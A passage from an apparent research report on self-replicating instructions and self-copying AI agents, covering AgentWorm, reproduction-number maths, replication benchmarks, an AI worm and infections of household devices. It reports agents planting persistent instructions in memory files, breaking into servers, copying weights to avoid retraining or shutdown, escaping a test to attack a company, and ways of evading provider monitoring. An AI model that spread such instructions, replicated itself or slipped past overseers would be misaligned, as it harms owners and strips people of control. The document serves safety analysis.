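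Steinberger also says that OpenClaw is "built for one trusted person per agent". People who share an agent share its access to files and accounts, so he advises groups to use separate agents and turn on the sandbox. This is sound advice about who may give an agent orders, but it doesn't cover what the agent reads. Even if only Ana ever gave her agent orders, it would still read strangers' posts whenever it checked the forum.

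A better objection is that owners choose different models, skills and chat services, so a text that takes over one agent may fail on another. AgentWorm succeeded far more often on some models than on others, and it needed changes to work on Hermes Agent. Default settings reduce this variety, though. Even without knowing which model a stranger's OpenClaw agent uses, an attacker can be fairly sure that it has a file called AGENTS.md and no sandbox.

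Some owners have presumably lost interest and abandoned their agents. If the computer is off or the subscription has lapsed, the agent can't spread anything. But a forgotten agent that is still running can spread content, because its heartbeat continues and its owner isn't reading what it posts. The count of active installations doesn't separate forgotten agents from supervised ones. Most agents depend on a commercial model whose provider can cut them off, although version 2.0 can also use a model that runs on the owner's computer.

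Professionals have failed too. In July, OpenAI's agents got out of their test even though experts ran them, and they attacked Hugging Face, which is itself an AI company. Sophos' *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security* argues that even organisations with deep experience in AI and security would struggle to configure OpenClaw safely. Sophos sells security services, so it has an interest in making this claim, but the survey of settings also supports it.

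Expertise may matter more after an infection than before it. OpenAI had records of what its agents had read and done, and staff who could stop the agents. Few people at home keep such records or would know what to look for in them. No agent in the trials removed AgentWorm's text on its own, so an owner would have to open AGENTS.md and recognise that some of its rules came from a stranger.

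## When would an infection grow instead of dying out?

An agent that nobody checks can repeat a stranger's instruction for weeks, reaching new readers each week. Whether an outbreak grows therefore depends on how persuasive the instruction is and how long agents keep repeating it. The reproduction number, R, combines the two.

### Building R from its parts

Suppose time passes in equal cycles, such as days. Three numbers then determine R:

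- c is the number of agents that read a carrier's output in each cycle.
- p is the chance that one of those readers becomes a carrier.
- g is the chance, in each cycle, that someone cleans the carrier or shuts it down.

A carrier creates c × p new carriers per cycle on average. If g stays the same, the carrier lasts 1/g cycles on average, just as a die takes six throws on average to show a six. Multiplying the two gives

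R = c × p / g

R is above 1, and the outbreak grows, when p is above g / c.

Suppose five agents a day read what Ana's agent posts, and each day Ana has a one-in-twenty chance of finding the tip about dates in its memory file and deleting it. The tip stays there for 20 days on average and is read 100 times, so it replaces itself if just one of those readings leads another agent to adopt it. If Ana were more attentive, or if the agent forgot the tip after a single day, a much larger share of readers would have to adopt it.

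| Chance of cleaning per cycle (g) | Average life of a carrier | Readings, with c = 5 | Growth needs p above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 cycles | 100 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 2 cycles | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1 (nothing persists) | 1 cycle | 5 | 0.2 |

Persistence can therefore matter more than persuasiveness. With five readers per cycle, a text that persuades 15% of them but lasts one cycle has an R of 0.75 and dies out, while one that persuades only 2% but lasts 20 cycles has an R of 2 and grows. An attacker may gain more by getting a mediocre text into AGENTS.md than by improving its wording.

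This advantage depends on new readers, so persistence helps most on a large forum where the readers keep changing. In a closed chat of six agents, a carrier can infect at most five others, however long it lasts. Repeated readings by the same agents help less than the formula predicts.

Papadopoulos and colleagues write that a text will tend to spread exponentially if agents meet more than 1/p others. This is a shorter version of the condition above, because c / g is the number of agents that a carrier meets in its lifetime. The rule for Agent Smith's picture also has this form, with c equal to one half.

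A text can do harm even if its R is below 1. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese technology company Tencent, gives a formula for the average size of an outbreak that can't sustain itself. If all agents are alike, the average is 1 / (1 − R) carriers, including the first, which is two carriers at an R of 0.5 and ten at 0.9. At an R of 0.9, an attacker who planted a text in 1,000 agents by broadcast could therefore end up with about 10,000 carriers, even though the spread between agents was dying out.

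### AgentWorm's projection

Zhang and colleagues used their laboratory results to project how AgentWorm might spread among 40,000 OpenClaw agents, roughly the number of active installations. They assumed that each agent is in contact with five others per cycle and that a carrier infects each contact at the rate found in the trials, which ranged from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5. In their model, owners clean a fixed share of the carriers each cycle, and a cleaned agent can catch the worm again.

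In this model, the number of carriers rises until owners clean agents as fast as the worm infects new ones. If owners clean 5% of carriers per cycle, the share of agents carrying the worm levels off at 95% to 97%, depending on which language model the agents run. If owners clean half the carriers per cycle, it levels off at 37% to 58%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that cleaning alone can't prevent a large outbreak.

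Zhang and colleagues give the worm an "R0" of 4.2 on Minimax-M2.5, which is five contacts times 84%. This counts new infections per cycle, not over a carrier's lifetime. With 5% cleaning, a carrier lasts 20 cycles on average, so c × p / g is 84. They also calculate a ratio that accounts for cleaning, which ranges from 21 to 32 across the models. It is lower than c × p / g because they first convert the chances per cycle into continuous rates. They say that any R0 above 1 guarantees an outbreak, but an R0 of 0.5 per cycle would also be enough if carriers lasted 20 cycles.

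The projected worm dies out in one case, when each agent has one contact per cycle, the success rate is the average of 63%, and owners clean half the carriers per cycle. Yet c × p / g is 1.26 in this case, which would mean slow growth. The results differ because the two calculations assume different timing. The simple formula gives every new carrier at least one cycle to spread the text, while Zhang and colleagues' version in effect lets an owner clean a new carrier before it has passed anything on. This makes little difference when cleaning is rare, but when it is frequent, the outcome may depend on whether the owner checks the agent before or after its next post.

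### How much the assumptions matter

Zhang and colleagues call five contacts per cycle conservative, but they didn't measure the number or say how long a cycle lasts. If a cycle is a half-hour heartbeat, each agent has 240 contacts a day, and a 5% cleaning rate per cycle means that owners find the worm after ten hours on average. If a cycle is a day, each agent has five contacts a day, and owners take 20 days on average to find the worm. With a half-hour cycle, the number of contacts seems too high, and owners seem more alert than the evidence on home users suggests.

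In the trials, a single contact could also involve several attempts at persuasion, so an agent that skims five forum posts has not had a contact in this sense.

Success rates would probably be lower outside the laboratory, but by Zhang and colleagues' formula, the worm could still spread at much lower rates. With five contacts and 5% cleaning, a success rate of only 2% would still leave about 46% of agents infected, and the rate would have to fall to about 1% for the worm to die out. But errors in the assumed number of contacts and average success rate multiply. If both were a tenth of the assumed values, R would be 0.63 and the worm would die out.

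The projection also assumes that every agent is equally likely to meet any other. A carrier would then keep meeting uninfected agents until most of the population had the worm. Real agents share chats with the same few others, so a worm that has infected everyone in one chat can spread further only if a member also belongs to another chat.

### R measured in a simulation

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured R among simulated users with OpenClaw agents instead of assuming the number of contacts. The agents couldn't message one another. Each agent read and wrote files for its own user, such as reports and handover notes, and the users exchanged these files. An infected agent saved the instruction in its memory and put it into files it wrote later, so the instruction reached other agents only when users unknowingly shared those files.

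The largest simulations had 30 agents and began with the instruction in three files. Agents infected early created an average of 1.3 to 2.1 new carriers each, depending on the model. This average, R, then fell below 1 as uninfected agents became scarce. By the end, the instruction had reached 60% to 80% of agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, the most resistant of the four models, and at least 77% of agents running the others.

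These are the most direct measurements of R so far, but they are rough because they rest on three runs and only 19 to 30 early carriers per model. One agent that infected 19 others accounts for much of the highest value. Infected agents also sent their files to the attacker's server, which helped the attack by adding a clean copy of the text. The simulation had no owners who noticed the instruction and removed it.

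In smaller simulations, a low supply of infected files limited the spread more than the agents' resistance did. An agent that read an infected file adopted the instruction 69% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, but only 18% to 55% of the files that clean agents read were infected. As a result, the number of infected agents in the large simulations rose fairly steadily, by about one every two time steps, rather than doubling repeatedly.

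Carriers varied widely around these averages. Over half of the infected agents (53%) infected nobody, while the fifth that infected the most others caused 69% of the infections. Timing explains part of this, since agents infected near the end had little chance to spread anything, but 43% of those infected in roughly the first half also infected nobody. So even when R is well above 1, a single carrier may well infect nobody, and an attacker can improve the odds of an outbreak by starting with several.

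The simulation also shows a difficulty with g. One infected file directly infected 14 agents over 41 time steps, long after the agent that wrote it had finished with it. Wiping an agent's memory doesn't remove the files and posts it has already produced, and one of them may infect the same agent again. An agent that its owner cleans after a day may therefore still contribute to R after that.

### Who reads what

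The evidence from Moltbook doesn't support the assumption that every agent has five contacts. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) found that 93.5% of comments in the site's first three and a half days received no reply. Agents may have read comments without answering them, so this figure doesn't measure c, but it suggests that the kind of long exchange in which AgentWorm persuaded agents was rare on Moltbook. The paper also found that 34.1% of messages were exact duplicates of "viral templates". These duplicates could come from rapid spread or from an owner's script.

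Attention on the site was very uneven. According to *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026), the top 10% of agents received nearly half of all interactions. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that no agent gained a lasting position of influence, and that even the most commented-on agents received a small share of the total. These findings are compatible if the top 10% shared the attention without any one agent dominating.

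An average of five readers per agent could mean that 90 agents have one reader each and ten have 41. Most carriers would then infect no other agents, but one popular carrier could infect dozens. If the popular agents also read more than others, they are more likely to catch the text, and R is higher than a calculation using the average c would give. On Moltbook, well-connected agents mostly interacted with poorly connected ones. A text could pass easily from a popular agent to many obscure ones, but might not then easily reach another popular agent.

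A self-replicating text can die out if it has to pass through a single agent to reach the others. Papadopoulos and colleagues gave such a text to one of six agents working on a shared coding project. When that agent could message all the others, the text often spread. When it could message only one, which had to pass the text on to the rest, few agents adopted it. The researchers had refined these texts in the first arrangement, where a text only had to be passed on once, so a text refined for the second might do better.

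Other features of a network may matter less. In the smaller simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the share of agents infected had almost no correlation with the group's size, its density or the number of readers per file. With the more resistant models, similar groups ranged from no infections to complete infection. The result seems to have depended on which files the text got into and who happened to read them. These simulations don't show what happens in a network with separate parts, because every group was designed so that the text could reach all its agents.

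A forum's ranking system also affects c, because a post with many votes can stay near the top and reach far more agents. A text that includes instructions to vote for it as well as repeat it can therefore increase its own c. People can also increase c by sharing a striking post on another site or pasting it into a group chat. This sharing can carry the text between communities whose agents have no contact with each other.

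Sometimes agents have contacts that nobody intended. Wu and colleagues tested mini-SWE-agent, a popular program that runs each coding agent in its own container. With the default settings, one container could read a file from another over a shared network. The researchers supplied the address, so the test doesn't show that an agent would find the connection by itself. But OpenAI's agents found one another in a test that was supposed to keep them apart, so operators should check that c is zero rather than assume it.

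### Many agents on one model

A mix of models and settings lowers p because the text fails on some of them. If R is 2 and half of a carrier's readers switch to a setup that can't save the text, R falls to 1 and the outbreak stops growing.

However, an average over the whole population can be misleading. Suppose one agent in ten runs a model that adopts a certain instruction 5% of the time, and the other models never adopt it. With random mixing, the average p is 0.5%. If c is 5 and g is 0.05, R is 0.5 and the instruction dies out. But agents that run the same model may work for the same company or meet in the same chat. If nine-tenths of the agents that read a carrier's posts run the susceptible model, R is 4.5 and the instruction spreads within that group, but rarely beyond it.

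Wu and colleagues replace the single R with a table. Each entry is how many new carriers on one model each carrier on another model creates. The table's largest eigenvalue, a kind of overall growth factor, takes the place of R. Filling in the table would require knowing which models read one another's output and how quickly carriers on each model recover. The researchers say these rates still need to be measured in running systems.

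They did measure something close to p, under conditions that favoured adoption. They gave agents the record of a half-finished task whose previous steps led up to a forbidden action, and told them to continue. Across the four models in the main comparison, the agents carried out the action in 40% to 95% of cases, which was 5 to 45 percentage points more often than when a user simply asked for it. On ordinary tasks, the agents did something forbidden at most 5% of the time. So an agent that would hardly ever start misbehaving by itself may readily continue what another agent began. The test had only 20 scenarios. Also, p on a forum is probably much lower, because a stranger's post doesn't arrive as the reader's own unfinished work.

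Papadopoulos and colleagues found that agents with no task or established identity were more susceptible, and that harmful texts spread less well than benign ones. A harmless text may also have an advantage in g, because an owner is more likely to notice when an agent starts deleting files than when it starts giving advice about dates.

### Wording that wears out

AgentWorm's direct messages succeeded in 74% of hops. If that rate is the same at every hop, the formula needs no extra term, because p already accounts for readers that fail to become carriers. A single chain would have only a 22% chance of surviving five hops, but an outbreak consists of many chains. A carrier that reaches ten agents would still create more than seven new carriers on average.

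An outbreak that grows quickly at first can still die out if each copy works less well than the one before. Suppose R starts at 4 and falls by 30% with each hop, as the request to pass the text on becomes vaguer. The first carrier creates four more, which create about 11. The number of new carriers per hop rises to about 30 at the fourth hop, then declines because R has fallen below 1. The outbreak ends after reaching about 130 agents.

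*Share-Borne AI Virus* reports some evidence of such decay in a variant of the file-sharing simulation without the attacker's server, where agents had to reproduce the text from memory. Carriers at the first hop left the text out of 32% of the files they wrote, and carriers at the second and third hops left it out of about 65%. The surviving copies were mostly accurate, so the decay came mainly from omission rather than rewording. The sample was very small, with only five files still carrying the text at the third hop.

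An infection can keep spreading even as its message changes. In some of the chains that Papadopoulos and colleagues ran, the infection rate held steady after the original ideology had faded.

Decay won't necessarily end an outbreak, because some copies may be more likely to be copied again. If one of the 130 carriers in the example happened to add "repeat this word for word", its version might keep an R above 1 while the others died out. Some of the most successful texts in Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiments contained this kind of instruction. But the researchers selected texts deliberately, which is much faster than waiting for a helpful change to appear by chance on a forum.

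Experiments on a different kind of copying suggest the same. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) studied very small models that each wrote the program and training text for their successor. Selection favoured the models that made fewer copying errors. In the simplest version of the experiment, every copy with an error failed, because almost any change breaks a computer program. A forum post can still work after a lot of rewording, so selection for exact copying is probably weaker there. Exact copying can also be a disadvantage, since Moltbook's suspensions for duplicate text would have raised g for a version that never changed.

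## Could an agent copy itself, and not only its instructions?

An agent that copies itself doesn't need other agents to obey it. It can copy only its configuration files (agent replication) or the model as well (weight replication). So far, people have argued about agent replication more than they have tested it. Several laboratories have tested weight replication, nearly always by ordering a model to do it.

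### The case for agent replication

The fullest argument that an agent could copy itself comes from eggsyntax's *Personality self-replicators*. According to eggsyntax, an OpenClaw agent has only about 50 KB of files to copy, and current models can easily move them to a server and start the copy there.

In the essay's harmless example, Alice asked her agent BobClaw for a copy, and her account paid for it. The worrying cases are those where nobody controls the copy, perhaps because its owner has stopped paying attention. Eggsyntax got the idea from Moltbunker, a project that advertises a network where agents can copy themselves without a central gatekeeper. Eggsyntax thought Moltbunker was probably a cryptocurrency scam, and a commenter who looked into it found no working demonstration. But eggsyntax also thought a working equivalent might well appear within a year.

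The harder part is paying to run the copy. Some companies offer free servers, but an agent also has to pay for its model. It might use a credit card number that its owner gave it, or a browser that is still logged in to a payment service. A copy without an owner would eventually have to earn its own money. People have already tried to make agents fund themselves through gig work, prediction markets and new cryptocurrency tokens. Many of these attempts fail, and the reported successes are hard to check because some people sell guides to making money with OpenClaw. The main reason to expect some agents to succeed is that they can work for much less than a person.

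Copying doesn't solve the money problem. Suppose an agent costs $100 a month to run, earns $60 and has $1,000 saved. Alone, it lasts 25 months. If it divides its savings among ten copies with the same costs and earnings, they all run out after two and a half months. Growth can continue only if the copies earn more than they cost or if somebody else pays, such as an owner who doesn't notice the charges.

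One commenter on *Personality self-replicators* argued for dividing the money anyway, because today's agents are bad at holding on to it. The commenter estimated that one ether, a unit of cryptocurrency, buys about 500 million tokens of model use. A parent could split that among 100 copies, giving each enough for 5 million tokens, and if a thief emptied one wallet, the other 99 copies would carry on. The commenter expected large numbers of cheap and rather incompetent copies, and put the chance of seeing them by the end of 2026 at 50%.

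### Objections from the comments

Another commenter was running an OpenClaw agent for research and found it passive. It asked permission before acting, and half the time it didn't do what its owner wanted. The commenter argued that only the leading models were good enough to keep such an agent going, and that these models were expensive and so unlikely to act that way that even someone deliberately trying to build a self-perpetuating agent would fail.

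A third commenter pointed to websites' defences against bots. Almost every agent they had used failed a common test for telling people from programs, which could stop an agent from opening the account it needs to rent a server.

The point about accounts applies mainly to an agent that starts with nothing. BobClaw didn't have to open an account, because it had Alice's. The point about unwilling models may not hold for long. The commenter who made it expected freely downloadable models to match the leading models of March 2026 within six to nine months, and users can remove those models' tendency to refuse.

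### When copies begin to differ

An agent can edit its own files, so a copy may soon differ from its parent. Some versions will earn more, hide better or copy themselves more readily, and those will leave more descendants. eggsyntax argues that this selection would add to the problem-solving that each agent already does. A computer virus copies itself easily but can't work out how to get around an obstacle, whereas a replicating agent could do both. As one commenter noted, the agent could also devise an improvement and start a copy that has it, rather than wait for a lucky change.

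One commenter expected this to run out of control, and eggsyntax replied that many evolutionary lineages die out. The outcome would depend largely on how well the agents hid from model providers and on whether a typical change to their files helped or harmed them. The money problem also limits selection, because if the first copies lose money, some variant has to become profitable before the savings run out, and the population may be gone within a few generations.

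### Test scores for the separate steps

*RepliBench*, a set of tests that the UK government's AI Security Institute published in April 2025, described this kind of replication before the essay did, and eggsyntax later credited it. The tests cover four abilities: obtaining a model's weights, setting up copies on new machines, obtaining money or computing power, and keeping control of the machines. An agent whose model stays on the provider's servers does not need the first ability.

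AISI tested seven leading models on 20 groups of tasks. In 15 of the groups, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. That is a generous standard, since a model that succeeds only 7% of the time has a 52% chance of at least one success in ten. The models were good at renting suitable servers and making cryptocurrency payments, which counts against the claim that agents can't manage these steps, although AISI simulated many of the services. They failed completely at an identity check that required a fake ID and a matching selfie, and they struggled to set up copies that would keep running.

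Later models did better. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites a December 2025 report in which AISI's measure of the ability to self-replicate rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. If this is an average over separate tasks, as in RepliBench, the chance of completing the whole process is lower. An agent with a 60% chance of success at each of four steps, and one try at each, would complete all four 13% of the time.

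Anthropic and OpenAI both gave autonomous replication less weight in their safety rules. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic once treated it as a trigger for stronger safeguards but had stopped doing so by 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays a model's release.

### Copying a model onto a machine that lets it in

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole process at once in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), using 32 models whose weights anyone can download. They told each one to replicate itself as a new running instance on a second machine, and gave it the login details but no directions. The agent had to work out how its own software fitted together, move the weights across and start both the model and the agent program. The researchers had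 also left some necessary packages off the list of software to install, so the agent had to notice what was missing.

Of the 32 models, 11 succeeded at least once in ten trials. The best two succeeded in 70% of trials, and a model of about 14 billion parameters, small enough for a mid-range personal computer, succeeded in 30%. The successful models were all released in 2024 or January 2025, so the ability is not new. But the second machine had the right hardware, and the agent needed only the login details to get into it. The task was also close to ordinary system administration, which models had practised a great deal.

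### Breaking in first

Air and colleagues, at the AI safety group Palisade Research, also required an agent to break in. They ordered it to get into a server they named, find login details there and install a working model together with the agent software. Each server ran a web application with one simple flaw that the researchers had planted, and had none of the extra defences a company would normally use. The application also contained the login details, which real applications rarely do.

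A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. The table gives results for eight of the ten models tested.

| Model | Refused the task | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 0% | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14% | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10% | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 56% | 33% | 15% |
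| Qwen3.5-122B | 62% | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 19% | 33% | 27% |

Only the two Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, which stay with Anthropic and OpenAI, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. The Claude and GPT results therefore measure how well those models can break in and set up a model. The rise in results within each family took less than a year.

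The researchers then launched new attacks from machines that agents had set up. Excluding refusals, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of runs at the second hop and 6% at the third. At those rates, each copy would have to attack roughly 11 to 16 suitable machines to produce one new copy on average, an R of 1. The model refused in 78% of runs at the third hop, and counting those refusals, its success rate there was about 1%.

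In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Nobody intervened after the first instruction. The machines were part of the experiment, and each had a planted flaw. Air and colleagues don't say how often such chains of copying failed.

A real replicator would also have to find machines that are reachable from the internet, poorly protected and equipped with powerful graphics processors (GPUs). Few servers meet all these conditions. The weights of the larger Qwen model alone take up about 119 GB. Air and colleagues think finding such machines is probably the main bottleneck, but they didn't test it.

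### A worm on 33 machines

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm built mainly at the University of Toronto. It reduced the need for powerful machines by using a model that runs on a single GPU. When the worm took over a machine with a GPU, it installed a copy of the model there. On weaker machines, it installed only the agent software, which sent queries to an infected machine that had the model. The worm therefore combined weight replication with something close to agent replication, except that another victim's machine provided the model.

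The researchers built the worm to spread and released it on an isolated network of 33 machines, which they had seeded with common, publicly known weaknesses. In 15 runs of seven days each, the worm gained elevated access to 23.1 machines on average and copied itself to 20.4, or 62% of the network. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations.

Individual break-in attempts succeeded 44% of the time, according to Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks*. Most failures came from badly formed code rather than a poor plan, and the worm made up for them by running many copies in parallel. Guan and colleagues also wrote software that guided their small model through each stage and supplied technical details it lacked. Air and colleagues used general-purpose agent software, which may partly explain their lower success rates.

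An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so patching the flaws they exploit stops it. This worm worked out an attack for each machine. It also read published security advisories, which are meant for defenders, and used them to exploit three flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended. Online content therefore helped this worm spread, even though nobody had planted instructions in the text.

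### Models too large for the devices they could infect

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published a report on whether AI models could replicate using cheap household devices instead of a data centre. CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices* quoted the company as saying that small models might be only "months away" from doing this, and reported that stronger models could already replicate end to end.

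The experiments tested parts of the process separately. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, set up the software for running a model on eight of nine types of hardware. The researchers also spread a larger model, Gemma4-26B, across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. It produced 0.39 tokens per second, so a reply of 100 tokens would take more than four minutes.

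To test spread, the researchers used eight simulated Android devices, each with an open control port that required no login. They started an agent running on GLM-5.2, a downloadable model with 744 billion parameters, on one device and had it spread to the others. It reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. But Tom's Hardware points out that GLM-5.2 didn't copy itself. It ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device. No other downloadable model in the test could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2's help.

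Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that the open port makes their result an upper bound on real-world success, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026). They say the remaining obstacle is that the smallest model that can manage replication is still larger than the largest model that cheap devices can run. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models under 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence.

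The company projects that models of this size will be able to do so by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. The projection is based on a general index of AI ability, which may not track this skill. Better models wouldn't make the devices faster. At the measured speed, Anthropic estimates that setting up a new host would take Qwen3.5-9B 28 to 51 hours and Gemma4-26B 71 to 150 hours.

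Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 years of agents' work. The elapsed time could be much shorter because each newly infected device could help infect others. If each device could set up another every 28 hours, one device would become two million in under a month. If each copy of the model needed 15 devices and took 71 hours to add one more device, the same growth would take about a year and a half. Both calculations assume that no attempt fails and no device drops out, so real growth would be slower.

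### Copying that nobody ordered

In all these experiments, somebody told the agent to copy a model or built it to do so. The results therefore show what agents can do, but not whether they would do it on their own.

Pan and colleagues came closer to testing this with one of their models, Qwen2.5-72B. They gave it a file about an upgrade that would permanently shut down the current version, and asked it to analyse the file and try to keep the system and its ongoing processes running during the upgrade. The model copied itself in full to another server. The researchers had not mentioned copying, but they had asked for continued operation, and a copy was one way to provide it. They describe one successful case and give no success rate.

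Other studies also found that the situation matters. Air and colleagues cite *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they had access to a group of servers and were under operational pressure. They also cite a 2024 experiment in which Greenblatt and others trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied its own weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. AISI, however, has reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations.

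These findings are consistent if models copy themselves mainly when doing so serves another purpose, such as finishing a job or avoiding retraining. Similarly, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face because they thought it would help them pass a test. Agents also choose their own methods in smaller ways. According to Help Net Security, the Toronto worm rewrote a list of blocked addresses in its own code without being told to.

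Tests of whether models are inclined to copy themselves can mislead. AISI found that models sometimes noticed they were in a simulation and refused to continue, so a lack of attempts in tests is weaker evidence than it seems that models wouldn't try in real use. A test that stages a threat of shutdown can overstate the inclination if it makes copying the obvious next move.

Training may make agents more inclined to copy themselves. Companies increasingly train models to pursue long tasks independently. An agent with a distant goal does better if it survives and controls more resources, so Air and colleagues expect this training to encourage self-preservation. This is a prediction, and in their own tests GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time. But refusals were inconsistent, and researchers could get around them by describing the task as a contest or a safety test.

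An agent may not need any inclination of its own to replicate. In the chain across three continents, each copy passed on the original order along with the weights, so a person had to order replication only once. eggsyntax makes the same point about agents' files. It matters little whether a lineage starts with a deliberate command, a careless prompt or an ordinary prompt with an unlikely result. But each new copy can still refuse the order, as Qwen3.5-122B often did at the third hop.

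### Personas that people carry

A persona, a recognisable character that a model adopts in conversation, can also spread. In 2025, some people using GPT-4o talked with versions of it that claimed to have awakened and spoke about recursion and becoming more than a tool. These personas persuaded users to share prompts that brought out the same character, and other users tried the prompts in their own chats. eggsyntax refers to two essays on this, *The Rise of Parasitic AI* and *Persona Parasitology*, and treats it as a separate phenomenon because it needs people to spread the persona.

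Each hop requires one person who likes the persona enough to share it and another who tries the prompt. This limits how fast it spreads, but it avoids some of the obstacles that agents face, because people already have accounts, pay for them and pass tests designed to keep out bots. But the personas depended heavily on one model, GPT-4o. Users who pasted the same material into a different model usually didn't get the same character, and the wave faded after OpenAI changed how GPT-4o responded and later removed it from its chat service.

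In April 2026, researchers published an experiment on whether such a persona could direct its own move to other models. They first trained a version of GPT-4o to support a persona taken from an online community. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 interview the persona about which traits a successor should keep and turn the answers into specifications. The two models produced 50 conversations from these specifications, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of GPT-4o on those conversations.

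To test whether the models had adopted the persona, they asked each one to rate seven possible identities from −2 to +2, without giving it the persona's prompt. Each model's score was its rating of the persona minus its average rating of the other six identities. Ordinary GPT-4o scored −1.08, and the newly trained copy scored +1.38. When they trained Llama 3.3 70B, a model from another company, on the same conversations, its score rose only from +0.25 to +0.42. The persona's own choices therefore worked well on the model it came from, but there was little sign that the persona transferred to a different one.

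In a second test, the original persona was shown pairs of answers and could not reliably tell its own from those of either successor, but both successors had the persona's prompt. Without the prompt, the original beat the new GPT-4o in 49 of 50 pairs, so much of the resemblance came from text that anyone could have pasted in. The researchers also arranged the transfer and supplied the training tools and the helper, so the persona directed the move but did not start it.

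### What these routes need from the internet

Of these routes, only the personas that people pass around depend on shared online content, because other people have to be able to find the prompts. A public forum could still help an agent replicate by helping it get money. eggsyntax notes that agents could ask for donations and, once some of them had money, get it from one another. People might also help, and one developer has already started a project to build self-replicating agents and release them, apparently because he likes the idea.

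## Could an outbreak be stopped, and how much harm could it do?

An agent that copies itself needs a server and a model, and a self-replicating instruction needs a place to appear and agents that read it. Other people run most of these services and could interrupt the spread.

| Who | What they can see | How fast they could act | What defeats them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The text of each request, including the agent's configuration files | Minutes, for a known text or account | Other providers, stolen accounts, models on private hardware |
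| Forum or chat service | Posts and votes, unless the messages are encrypted | Minutes, for a known text | Rewording, other platforms, text already in agents' files |
| Skill marketplace | Uploaded packages and download counts | About a day, with daily scans | Hostile directions in ordinary language, packages already installed |
| Web host | The page and the addresses that visit it | Hours or days after a complaint | The same page at a new address |
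| Software maintainers | Bug reports and some usage data | Days, for a new version | Owners who don't update |
| Payment services | Transactions | Minutes, for a card | Cryptocurrency, owners who pay without noticing |
| Owner | Everything on the computer | At once | Not looking, reinfection |

Most of them could act quickly once they knew what to look for, but they might not notice an outbreak for some time. *Personality self-replicators* points out that a copied agent on a rented server looks like any other web application that calls a language model. An agent that has picked up a harmless instruction is even harder to spot.

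### The model provider

COAI's *The Moltbot Phenomenon* describes OpenClaw's intelligence as "rented, not local", because the program sends its requests to models run by a handful of companies. Those companies are well placed to stop a spreading instruction. OpenClaw loads AGENTS.md at the start of each session, so text saved there soon reaches the provider, which could search for it, block the request or alert the owner.

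A provider could also warn the model. The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026) reports that in the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, a one-paragraph warning cut the spread to almost nothing. Written rules did much less against AgentWorm, which still succeeded in 37% of trials under the strictest rules. The two studies used different models and texts, so it isn't clear which result is the better guide. An attacker who knew the wording of a standard warning could look for a text that gets around it.

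Two examples from July show that a provider may be slow to notice trouble. OpenAI had its agents' full records, but by its own account it took until 20 July to work out that they had probably carried out the attack of 11 to 13 July on Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in by then. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three incidents in which a Claude model broke into an outside organisation's systems during security tests, which Anthropic found by reviewing its transcripts. The tests dated back to April, according to the news agency Anadolu, so some of the evidence may have gone unread for months.

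Both companies were examining their own tests, and neither case involved text spreading between strangers' agents. Customer traffic is much larger than test traffic, and providers have privacy reasons not to read all of it.

Agents can also avoid a provider's controls. eggsyntax notes that an agent can switch to another company's model, or split a suspicious job into requests that each look innocent. TechRadar's *AI model 'self-replication' is only months away, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic's researchers raised another possibility, that a replicating agent could steal people's login details and run on their accounts. The agent would then look like an ordinary customer to the provider.

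### When the model runs elsewhere

In March 2026, eggsyntax thought that the few companies with leading models would have great power over the first replicating agents, because downloadable models were still poor at long tasks. That argument has weakened since then, because the downloadable model GLM-5.2 managed a simplified replication sequence in Anthropic's October experiment. The argument also never applied well to replicating instructions, because an agent can repost a paragraph without being good at long tasks. Anyone can download the weights of all five models that carried AgentWorm.

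But few people run models of that size at home. GLM-5.2 takes up more than a terabyte, according to Tom's Hardware, so most users rent access from a company that has the hardware. Several companies may offer the same downloadable model, and all of them would have to act to cut it off. Together, providers could cut off every agent except those whose models run on their owners' own machines.

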